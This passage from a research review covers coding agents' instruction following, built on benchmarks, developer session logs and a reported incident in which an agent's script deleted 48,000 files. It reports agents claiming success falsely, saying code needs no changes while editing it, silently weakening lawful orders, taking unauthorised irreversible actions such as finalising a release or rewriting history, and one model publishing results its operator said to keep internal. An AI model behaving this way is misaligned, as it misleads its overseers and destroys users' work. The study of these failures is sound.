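User messages and instruction files tied, ahead of tool descriptions, and skill descriptions ranked last. Based on Huang and colleagues' estimates from the 889 clear outcomes, a rule in the user's message would beat a contradictory one in a tool description about 76% of the time, and one in a skill description about 87% of the time. A user who types an exception to a standing rule in a project's instruction file has no such advantage. Only six of the nine models showed the full order, so a developer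 can't assume that any particular model will follow it.

Agents followed skill descriptions much more often when nothing contradicted them. In the main test, they followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts, although the two sets of rules differed. Agents may therefore follow a rule in a skill description for months, then break it once somebody writes a conflicting rule elsewhere.

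### Who decides whether an agent kept a rule

Software can check some rules, such as a required file name, but most need interpretation. In Harness-IF, GPT-5.2 helped decide about 87% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample again, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.16. Changing the judge lowered one model's score by 40 points and raised two others by 33, though each shift rests on only about ten verdicts.

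Another judge could therefore have produced a figure quite different from 85.9%, and the order of models ranked next to each other means little. The finding about defaults is firmer because it also held on the 5,013 verdicts that software alone decided. On these, all twelve models did worse on rules that opposed the defaults, by an average of 13.1 points.

The judges in the other two benchmarks agreed more closely with people. Wen and colleagues compared 400 of their judge's verdicts on rules with human decisions and found about 92% agreement. Zhu and colleagues had five engineers label 480 items, and their model judge matched the majority label on 89.4% of them, though it did less well on rules about order and priority.

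Even a good judge can distort strict compliance scores. A judge with 92% agreement could plausibly mark 5% of the rules an agent kept as broken. If these errors are independent, a turn in which the agent kept all 13 rules would get a perfect score only about half the time. Judges also pass some rules that an agent broke, so the overall score could be too low or too high.

Some rules may also have been impossible to keep. The engineers audited the rules for 50 ANCHOR tasks and judged 94% of the rules feasible. If the infeasible 6% were spread randomly across the benchmark, nearly four in ten tasks would contain at least one such rule, and no agent could keep every rule in those tasks. ANCHOR also includes rules that conflict on purpose, with instructions on which has priority. An agent that correctly breaks the lower-priority rule still loses its perfect score.

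### Longer conversations and changed rules

In MTAC-IFBench, each project starts with a basic program, and the user adds or changes features over five to ten turns. An instruction file contains up to eight standing rules, and each message can add or change up to two. The rules cover things like the language of code comments, the depth of nested loops, where files belong and the order of steps.

GLM-5.2, the best model, broke about 20% of the rules. Only GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved strict compliance in more than a tenth of turns, and all the models got worse as the conversation went on:

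| | Rules kept, turns 1–2 | Rules kept, turns 9–10 | Strict compliance, turns 1–2 | Strict compliance, turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

Strict compliance probably falls partly because agents have more rules to break late in a project, if earlier rules stay in force. But this doesn't explain why agents also follow a smaller share of individual rules. Only the longest projects reach turns 9 and 10, and those projects might be harder, but most of GLM-5.2's decline had already happened by turns 5 and 6.

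Agents had more trouble following changed rules than new ones. If a user first asks for comments in English and later in French, the conversation still contains the English rule, and the agent has to work out which one applies. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old rule interferes with the new one. This makes it harder to start with a vague request and correct it along the way.

Rules in the instruction file held up better over time than rules in the user's messages, and Wen and colleagues recommend keeping important rules there. The evidence for this advice is indirect, because they didn't test the same rules in both places. A file also helps only while somebody keeps it up to date.

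The harness also affected how well models followed rules. GLM-5.2 kept 80.4% of rules in Claude Code but 76.8% in OpenCode, and its strict compliance fell from 12.7% to 6.7%. Zhu and colleagues found a much larger effect for one small model, GPT-5.4-Mini, which passed 58.5% of all checks in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, another open-source harness. Other models did better in Cline.

### Keeping thirteen rules at once

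A model that keeps 80% of its rules can still break at least one rule in most turns, because most turns contain many rules. If an agent keeps each rule with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, it keeps all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ. For 13 rules at 80% each, this is 0.80¹³, or about 5.5%.

| Chance of keeping each rule | Chance of keeping all 13 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 25% |
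| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 99.2% | 90% |

To follow all 13 rules 90% of the time, an agent would have to follow each one about 99.2% of the time. An average MTAC-IFBench project involves about 91 checks over its seven turns, so even at that rate, the agent would break at least one rule in about half of the projects.

The failures are not independent, however. If they were, GLM-5.2's average rate would give a strict compliance of about 6%, but the actual figure was 12.7%. The same calculation gives about 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose actual figure was 11.1%. In ANCHOR, it predicts that Opus 4.8 would follow all of about eight rules in roughly 6% of tasks, but it did so in 19.0%. Part of the difference arises because some turns and tasks have fewer rules than others. The rest suggests that broken rules cluster, with an agent breaking none in some turns or tasks and several in others. The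 average rate for single rules is therefore a poor guide to strict compliance, which is better measured directly.

Failures may also cluster by rule. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instruction files from public projects with the changes agents made in those projects. They could check 2,053 rules using small scripts written by a language model. Agents followed the average rule 59.8% of the time, but they followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

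Many of these rules had only one to three relevant changes, which makes extreme results likely. Still, 86% of the rules with at least five relevant changes were at one extreme or the other. Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. Voria and colleagues checked a sample of 94 scripts and found that about three in ten did not test the rule correctly, often because they treated an example in the rule as a requirement. If a rule says to name files clearly, "as in `user_login.py`", such a script may fail every file with another name. This error probably explains some of the rules that agents seemingly never followed. Other scripts passed a change when they had nothing to check, which pushes the figures up.

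If the pattern is real, a team would gain more by finding the few rules its agent always breaks than by trying to make the agent slightly more careful overall. The team could then reword those rules or have ordinary software enforce them. Because an agent may follow five rules every time and always break a sixth, checking only a handful of rules might not find the ones it breaks.

### Which rules agents break, and why

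In Harness-IF, agents broke requirements, including stated minimums, at a rate of 23.8%, and prohibitions and upper limits at a similar rate, 20.8%. Unmet requirements made up 77.1% of the failures, forbidden actions and exceeded limits made up 20.8%, and the rest concerned preferences. Most of the difference in shares arises because the benchmark had more than three times as many verdicts on requirements as on prohibitions and upper limits.

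Omissions still deserve attention because they are harder to see. A reviewer reading the changed code will notice an unwanted new function more easily than a test the agent never ran.

Agents showed the same pattern in ANCHOR, keeping only 41.0% of the rules about reporting, 50.1% of those about workflow and 56.6% of those about testing. They did better on limits on what they could change, at 66.6%, and on security, at 68.7%, although the benchmark had only 49 security rules. An agent can keep many limits by doing nothing unusual, but a workflow rule requires it to take an extra step at the right moment. Voria and colleagues likewise found that agents kept rules about testing less often than rules about how to write the code.

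Agents had particular trouble with instructions about order. A developer may want the agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it, so that repeating the same steps can help show that the fix worked. Agents satisfied 46.7% of ordered pairs or sequences, compared with 58.1% of combinations of requirements that only had to be met together. The model judge was also least reliable on order, so the true gap is uncertain. In MTAC-IFBench, agents rarely broke rules about where to put a file or how to encode it, but they often failed to coordinate several steps, keep names consistent throughout a project or meet an exact numerical limit.

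Zhu and colleagues also tried to find the causes. A language model sorted 20,726 failures from seven models in both harnesses, and gave these explanations:

| Explanation | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice the rule | 38.2% |
| It gave something else priority | 21.9% |
| It kept only part of the rule | 14.5% |
| It misunderstood the rule | about 13% |
| The harness interfered | 6.9% |
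| The agent lacked the ability | 5.2% |

These labels are informed guesses that the language model made from the text of each rule and the judge's reasons. An agent that read a rule and lost track of it forty steps later could leave much the same record as one that never noticed it. The share attributed to the harness is probably too low, because a harness can influence what a model notices. That would fit the large differences between OpenCode and Cline.

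The small share of violations attributed to lack of ability suggests that the agents could have followed most of the rules they broke. If so, reminding the agent of the rules before it reports back, or having the harness make it go through a checklist, might help more than using a model that is better at programming. Zhu and colleagues propose that agents track rules better during the work but didn't test this.

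### What agents say about their own work

Broken rules matter more when agents don't report them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) is a small case study that gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks in a fictional company's business software. One rule required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled separate days and reported success. Another rule allowed orders only from American suppliers, and the agent chose suppliers with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names. The agent nearly always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

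Ivanov and colleagues blame the feedback the agent received. The business software immediately rejected a badly formed command but accepted an order that broke company policy. The models are now old, but the same thing can happen in programming, where a test suite usually catches a crash but misses a breach of the project's rules.

An agent's words and actions can also differ when it is supposed to have finished. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to refactor, which means to reorganise code without changing what it does. A simulated user asked each of five models for more refactoring ten times in a row, without ever saying what to improve. The models worked on 50 short programs and ten larger ones by students, all already in good shape. Measures of code quality improved mainly after the first request, but the agents left the code unchanged in only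 454 of 3,000 turns.

The agents broke no rule by continuing, since the user kept asking. More troubling, some agents wrote that the code needed no further changes but edited it in the same turn. Of the turns in which Claude Opus 4.8 said this, it edited the code in 24.3% on the short programs and 71.7% on the student programs. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 4.0% on the short programs.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Jiang and colleagues found the statements with a keyword search, and they counted a flagged turn as a false alarm if the agent had edited the code in that turn. By this standard, about 170 of some 600 flagged turns were false alarms. But the study also counts a flagged turn with an edit as a contradiction, so the same turns are treated as both search errors and agent failures. Someone would have to read them to tell which they are. For example, an agent that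 improves one function and writes "the rest is already clean" might trigger the search without contradicting itself.

The results on resumed editing don't depend on the search. On the short programs, Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three requests on average, sooner than any other model. When the user asked again, it resumed editing and, over the remaining turns, changed 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained. The user did ask, so this can be seen as obedience, but a developer who relies on an agent to say when a job is done should not expect it to keep to that judgement if the user keeps asking.

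### Newer models

None of these benchmarks tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models, so their scores are for models that are no longer the strongest. The most recent Claude model they tested is Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave five examples of that model's shortcomings relative to human researchers. One was a failure to follow instructions, and in three others the model ignored a correction. These examples show that the problem occurred in Anthropic's own work, but not how often.

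Progress between model versions is uneven. In MTAC-IFBench, the share of rules kept rose from 76.5% for GLM-5.1 to 80.4% for GLM-5.2, and strict compliance rose from 8.9% to 12.7%. In ANCHOR, strict compliance rose from 9.2% with GPT-5.3-Codex to 12.0% with GPT-5.4 in Cline, but fell from 12.3% to 11.5% in OpenCode. Even if a model gained four points per version, it would need several more versions to keep the 99.2% of rules required for reliable work with 13 rules.

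A newer model may also fail in a different way. When AlShikh gave models clear and lawful work orders, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 silently weakened or altered far more of them than most other models did. This shows that a model can understand an instruction and still not carry it out, a failure that better memory for rules would not fix. The tests used business documents with a single order each, so they don't show how either model would handle 13 rules in a coding project.

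## What goes wrong when developers use coding agents

A benchmark fixes the task and rules before the agent starts, but developers at work add requirements, change their minds and complain when something is wrong. Some publish records of their conversations with agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 such records from 1,639 software projects to find out what developers had complained about.

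### Finding the failures

The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About three fifths took place in code editors such as Cursor, where developers see the agent's changes beside the code. In the rest, developers used a command-line agent, usually Claude Code.

Tang and colleagues counted a failure, or "misalignment episode," only when the agent departed from what the developer had said or wanted and the developer visibly objected or corrected it. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint may make sense only in light of an earlier request. It listed 29,896 candidate episodes, with quotations as evidence.

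The same model then checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and rejected nearly half of the candidates. About two fifths of the rejected candidates rested mostly on the model's own standard of good conduct, such as criticism of an agent for an unrequested change that the developer never minded. The others relied on things the log didn't show, such as work the agent may have done outside the recorded chat.

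This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 sessions to see whether the model had missed any, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2 for coverage. The episodes are therefore a fairly reliable record of what developers complained about. GPT-5.4's labels are less reliable, matching the experts' labels 84% of the time for the type of failure, 72% for its cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The experts disagreed with each other about the cause in roughly a third of cases.

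### What developers complained about

| What the agent did | All episodes | In editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
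| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Got a command or tool call wrong | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

Some of the constraints that agents broke were about how to interact with the developer. Agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. Other constraints were about the code. For example, one developer wanted a minimal change to let a database column be empty, and the agent produced a full migration procedure.

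The requests that agents misread were usually ambiguous. One developer asked whether a list of memes could be split into pages, and the agent made the list load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Another developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slide's proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

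In most false reports, the agent claimed success too early. In one case, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. But when the developer tried the feature, they got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

The 38.3% is a share of failures. Tang and colleagues didn't count the rules that agents kept, so the figure doesn't measure how likely an agent is to break a given rule, and readers can't use it to check the rates that benchmarks report.

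The label "explicit" also covers some rules that nobody had clearly stated. Tang and colleagues' example of a broken constraint is a session in which the developer wanted help with passwordless login. The agent changed the configuration in a way that replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. Tang and colleagues say the agent should have inferred the rule against this once the loss became visible. Most people would call this a serious failure, but at first the agent failed to see what the developer would obviously want.

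### Clear instructions and vague ones

Tang and colleagues attributed 36.5% of the episodes to the agent failing to follow a clear instruction, and only 15.4% to vague or incomplete instructions. Acting before gathering enough information accounted for 11.1%, going beyond the requested scope for 9.5%, and losing track of earlier context for 4.3%. They couldn't determine the cause from the log in 26.9% of episodes.

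If these figures are right, clearer wording would directly address only about one episode in six. In the largest group, the developer had already been clear enough, so a better specification seems unlikely to solve most of the problem.

But the largest category, which covers nearly three quarters of the broken constraints, explains less than its name suggests. It is a catch-all for cases in which the agent had clearly received the instruction and no narrower cause fitted. The label therefore adds little to the fact that the agent broke a constraint, and it doesn't show whether the agent lost track of the rule or gave something else priority.

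Only 2.4% of episodes are labeled as cases where the agent's default habits overrode the developer's preference. Habit may cause many more of these failures than anyone can identify from a log, because a log contains only one run. Huang and colleagues could detect such habits by rerunning tasks without a rule.

Vague requests matter more in some kinds of failure than in others. They were a cause in 44.1% of the episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. When an agent built a scrolling list instead of page buttons, a written example of the buttons would probably have prevented the mistake. But repeating "stop asking me for confirmation" in a specification might have achieved nothing.

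### What the failures cost

In 90.5% of the episodes, the harm was extra effort for the developer and lost trust in the agent. The developer had to reread the result, explain what was wrong and wait for another attempt. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to repair, most often by breaking the code.

Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of them, the agent did something the developer had not authorised. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote the project's saved history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved there. Nine of the eleven affected the project as a whole or systems outside it, where undoing a code edit doesn't help.

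The count of eleven is uncertain because GPT-5.4 did worst at labeling severity. Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions and report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes with either model. That is reassuring, but 2% is a much looser limit than 0.07%. Even eleven cases in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900, would mean roughly one case every two days at a company that ran 1,000 similar sessions a day.

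Developers also did much to keep the damage small. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, partly because people rarely write back to confirm that a fix worked. In 91.5% of these resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. The gap is partly due to the method, which didn't count mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before the developer objected. Still, Tang and colleagues reasonably warn that the protection of constant developer review may disappear as agents work for longer in the background.

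When command-line agents caused damage, it affected the state of the project in 31.0% of cases and outside systems in 7.8%, compared with 12.7% and 1.6% for agents in editors. Command-line agents more often publish websites, change a project's history and call other services. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the command line itself may not explain the difference.

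### A falling rate and a rising share

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of episodes.

A type of failure can become rarer and still account for more of the total if other failures decline faster. Suppose developers object 20 times per 100 messages in one month, including six times about broken constraints. A year later, they object ten times per 100 messages, including four times about broken constraints. The share has risen from 30% to 40%, although objections about broken constraints have fallen by a third. Because total objections halved, those about broken constraints would have become more common only if their share had more than doubled.

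Most likely, agents improved faster at programming than at following instructions. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible, because model developers can score code automatically by running tests, while it is harder to score whether an agent followed a user's rules or described its work honestly. Programming and following instructions do seem to be fairly separate abilities, since sessions in which an agent broke a constraint contained faulty code less often than chance would predict.

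Part of the fall in the overall rate may have come from people moving from editors to the command line. Command-line sessions had about five episodes per 100 user messages, compared with about 13 in editor sessions, and most command-line sessions came late in the period. This shift would have lowered the average even if no agent had improved.

Tang and colleagues analysed each group separately to check whether the same shift explained the changing shares. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both groups. The share of false reports also rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant, so the evidence for that rise is weaker.

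### Failures that nobody mentions

A study of complaints misses the problems developers tolerate or fix themselves. A developer may fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it, but will probably complain when the agent ignores a constraint for the third time. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes broken constraints more visible than small coding errors. This may have helped put broken constraints at the top of the table.

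Developers can't complain about flaws they never notice, either. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) ran a security scanner on projects before and after each saved change. When the agent had written more than 99% of the code, the changes introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. One rule about a setting in automated build files produced a third of the warnings, so many may be minor. But almost every user wants secure code without having to ask for it, and a vulnerability can remain in a program long after the user has left the conversation satisfied.

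The people in both studies also chose to publish their sessions, using tools that record them. These people are probably keener on agents than most programmers. Their projects are public, so neither study covers the private code that many companies work on.

### Sessions that succeed after many corrections

SWE-chat is a growing collection of sessions. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 projects. An early release supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't independent.

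Baumann and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. Two people who rated 100 sessions gave 88 of them a score of 50 or more. Yet in Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of their prompts.

The first figure counts sessions and the second counts prompts, so a few long, troubled sessions can raise the second much more than the first. If nine short sessions have four prompts each, one of them a correction, and a tenth session has 60 prompts, 39 of them corrections, then nine out of ten sessions go well, but users push back on half of all prompts (48 of 96). Real sessions are uneven in this way. SWE-chat averages about 13 prompts per session, while the median Claude Code session in Tang and colleagues' data had five.

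A session can also contain many corrections and still end well. The model rating the sessions was instructed to give heavy weight to how each one ended, so an agent that needed four corrections and then finished the job could score highly. Some corrections also aren't the agent's fault, because Baumann and colleagues include changes of direction by the user, such as "actually, let's do X instead". The most common type of user in the collection was what they call the expert nitpicker, who keeps the same goal throughout and asks for one precise adjustment after another.

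The success rate is probably too high, though. A score of 50 is a low threshold for success, and users who abandon everything the agent wrote usually leave no record, because the recording tool publishes a session only when the user saves some code. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, the average score would be 58.6 instead of 73.2. By the same arithmetic, the share scoring at least 50 would drop from 87.5% to 70%.

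The pushback rate is uncertain too. A small model classified the prompts, and it agreed with people only 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. Baumann and colleagues found pushback, excluding interruptions, on roughly 46 prompts per 100, while Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 messages in command-line sessions, most of them from SWE-chat's first release. The definitions explain much of this difference. One episode may include several complaints about the same mistake, and Tang and colleagues excluded any candidate that the quotations didn't clearly support. Developers therefore have to correct something in anywhere from one message in 20 to almost one in two, depending on the definition.

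Users' saved changes included 59.4% of all the code that agents wrote, and users chose to leave out most of the rest. The figure was 44.3% in the April release. Agents may have improved since then, but the collection also more than tripled in size and the share of Claude Code sessions fell, so the two figures describe different groups of users and tools.

The lowest-rated sessions had simpler problems. Baumann and colleagues read the worst 50 and found that users had often stopped the agent before it delivered anything, or that the agent had produced work unrelated to the request. In another session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, and it began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and resent the request word for word.

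### Agents that drift from the task

In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent used by thousands of developers at Meta. They read hundreds of runs that developers had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into types. They then had a language model look for the same types in about 43,000 ordinary runs, whether or not anyone had complained.

The model found at least one problem in 29.2% of the runs. One of the main types was what Nanda and colleagues call specification drift, in which the agent departs from the user's request (the "specification" here is that request, not a separate document). The agent failed to follow instructions in 16.0% of runs and made unrequested changes in 6.6%. It repeatedly misused its tools in 14.0% of runs and got stuck in a loop in 5.2%.

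In runs with two models that are now old, the agent failed to follow instructions less often with the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs compared with 18.7%). But it got stuck in loops more often with Opus (3.6% compared with 2.2%).

Nanda and colleagues then tried to correct agents while they worked. Their system, Wink, has a second model read the record of the run every few steps. If it finds a problem, the harness adds a reminder, hidden from the user, to the agent's input. One user asked for a code review with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started reading the code without the tool. After a reminder, it ran the tool as requested.

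A model that read the next 15 steps classified 87.8% of drifting agents that received a single reminder as having returned to the task. For agents that needed several reminders, the figure was 78.5%. But some of the agents would have recovered anyway, and Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which a reminder arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

They also ran comparisons that allow for this. In one, the second model flagged a problem in 18.6% of its checks when the system sent no reminders and in 15.1% when it did. In a 15-day trial with half of the users, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session. So the reminders helped, but much less than the recovery rates suggest. The 4.2% figure may understate the benefit a little, because a reminder sometimes made a drifting agent stop and consult the user, which added a message to the session.

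Zhu and colleagues' analysis of benchmark failures suggested that agents break some of the rules they are given because they don't notice them. If that is often the cause, a reminder should work. Reminders did sometimes work, but when Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of agents that hadn't recovered, they found that 37% had ignored the reminder as well.

### Forty-eight thousand deleted files

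Rare accidents hardly show up in averages, but one from September 2026 shows how an agent can do great harm while trying to do what its user asked. Antipov (2026) describes it in detail in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. A developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. The refresh was part of rebuilding a testing environment for software that analyses stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

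The existing script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there too. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. By the developer's count, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project, including part of its version history. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The developer had no current backup elsewhere.

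All of this comes from the developer's own Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since been deleted, and Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

On this account, the agent understood the request but mistook the links for folders inside the copy. Antipov mentions no explicit order to leave the original alone, though anyone asking for a new copy would take that for granted. Such an order might not have saved the files, because an agent making this mistake could run the same script under the rule "change only the copy" and treat the deletions as changes to the copy. A list of the files the script was about to delete would have exposed the mistake, and a backup would have allowed the files to be restored. Claude Code can also restrict which files its commands may reach, but Antipov points out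 that on Windows this protection requires an additional Linux system.

The agent was still careless. It had just written an untested script to delete things, and it didn't first check what the folders were. The closest cause in Tang and colleagues' scheme would be acting before gathering enough information.

One way to tell misunderstanding from disobedience is to ask whether the agent would have done the same thing if it had known the facts. An agent that knew where the links led would presumably have left them alone. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that followed a task's instructions over its operator's and published results the operator had told it to keep internal.

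The session with the deleted user accounts contains some of both. The agent may not have realised that its first change would destroy the data. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for its next change, which would have deleted the accounts again, because the developer had already complained angrily and at length about the first deletion.

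## Unclear requests and whether agents ask about them

The developer who wanted a list of memes split into pages got endless scrolling, but the agent broke no rule. The request didn't specify page buttons, and both designs show a long list a little at a time. When a request leaves a choice open, the agent picks a plausible default and often doesn't mention that it made a choice. Tang and colleagues attributed 15.4% of the failures they studied to vague or incomplete instructions, but that share excludes any choice the developer never noticed.

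### Defaults that pass the tests

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how often such defaults differ from what the developer wanted. They removed some requirements from each of 49 short programming problems and gave each shortened version, with one test, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. One original problem asked for the unique values in a list, sorted in ascending order. The shortened version asked only for the unique values, and its test used a list already in order, so code that didn't sort could still pass. Every program that passed this test failed a hidden test for sorting.

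On average, 54.5% of Claude's passing programs and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one of the removed requirements. These rates depend heavily on which requirements the researchers removed. For example, one function had to swap upper and lower case but reverse any text without letters, and a programmer would be unlikely to guess the second rule.

Claude wrote five programs for each problem. In 45 of the 47 problems with at least one passing program, the passing programs either all met the removed requirements or all broke at least one. A developer who ran a vague request several times and compared the programs would therefore probably find them consistent and not notice that the request was missing a requirement.

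### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent could avoid a wrong default by asking the user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this. GPT-4o shortened 500 real software issues, which removed details such as error messages. An agent received either the full or the short version and could question a simulated user who had the full text.

The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned them. When the prompt said that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the short versions and only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts that allowed questions. When encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 did so on nearly every issue, whether or not anything was missing.

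Those models are old, but later ones also miss many gaps. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The table gives the share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about.

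| Model and task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

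Pass rates fall steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so one that asks about three of four gaps still fails. The last column is a fairer measure, and on coding tasks every model missed more than 60% of the gaps.

When the GPT models failed, they usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that they lacked information. Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on what it noticed. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

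Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help models much in noticing what a request leaves out. Fang, Li and colleagues (*ClarifyCodeBench*, 2026) removed one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks and found that extra reasoning improved the code but barely helped models identify the missing details. Training may work better. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model with a reward for each question that addressed a real gap and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model then asked better questions and passed more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about code, although the researchers tested on just 30 tasks of each kind.

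According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that in ordinary use, Claude Code stops to ask a question on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. The finding doesn't show how many necessary questions Claude Code fails to ask.

### What makes a question useful

In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, Llama 3.1 asked general questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" and learned little. Deepseek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user often couldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first, then asked mainly about how the program should behave. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder six, yet the two models got about the same amount of information.

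Good questions often have short answers that change the program. Fang and colleagues give examples such as whether a range includes its endpoints and how to break a tie in score. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that selects questions by whether the answer would change the program's behaviour. On Fang and colleagues' tasks, the method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did, with a better balance between missed and unnecessary ones.

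An agent also needs to explore a project before it can ask good questions. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. A specification stage that collects all questions before the agent has opened the project would probably miss most of the important gaps.

### How much the answers help

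Vijayvargiya and colleagues also ran a version in which agents had to ask questions. Compared with how many issues each model solved when given the full text, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many and Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many. These figures may be slightly high, because the simulated user could also tell the agent which files to change.

In a harder test, agents have to build whole programs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent interviews a simulated client, then builds the software without further help.

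| Tasks passed | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models after asking questions, at 67%. The prompt told agents to ask about missing details, so the experiment measures how much the answers help, not whether agents would have noticed the gaps themselves. It also exaggerates how much not asking hurts performance, because the tests rely on exact input and output formats that an agent could hardly guess.

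Asking questions closed half to two thirds of the gap between unclear requests and complete requirements. The remaining gap probably comes more from questions that agents didn't ask than from answers they misunderstood. When Li and colleagues quizzed the models on requirements that the client had fully explained, the models got only 2.8% to 6.4% wrong.

### Gaps the user doesn't know about

An agent can't fill some gaps by asking, because the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that most timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. An agent could find this in the records before the owner hears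 about it from customers.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56% of first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. An agent could have inferred from the project itself about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

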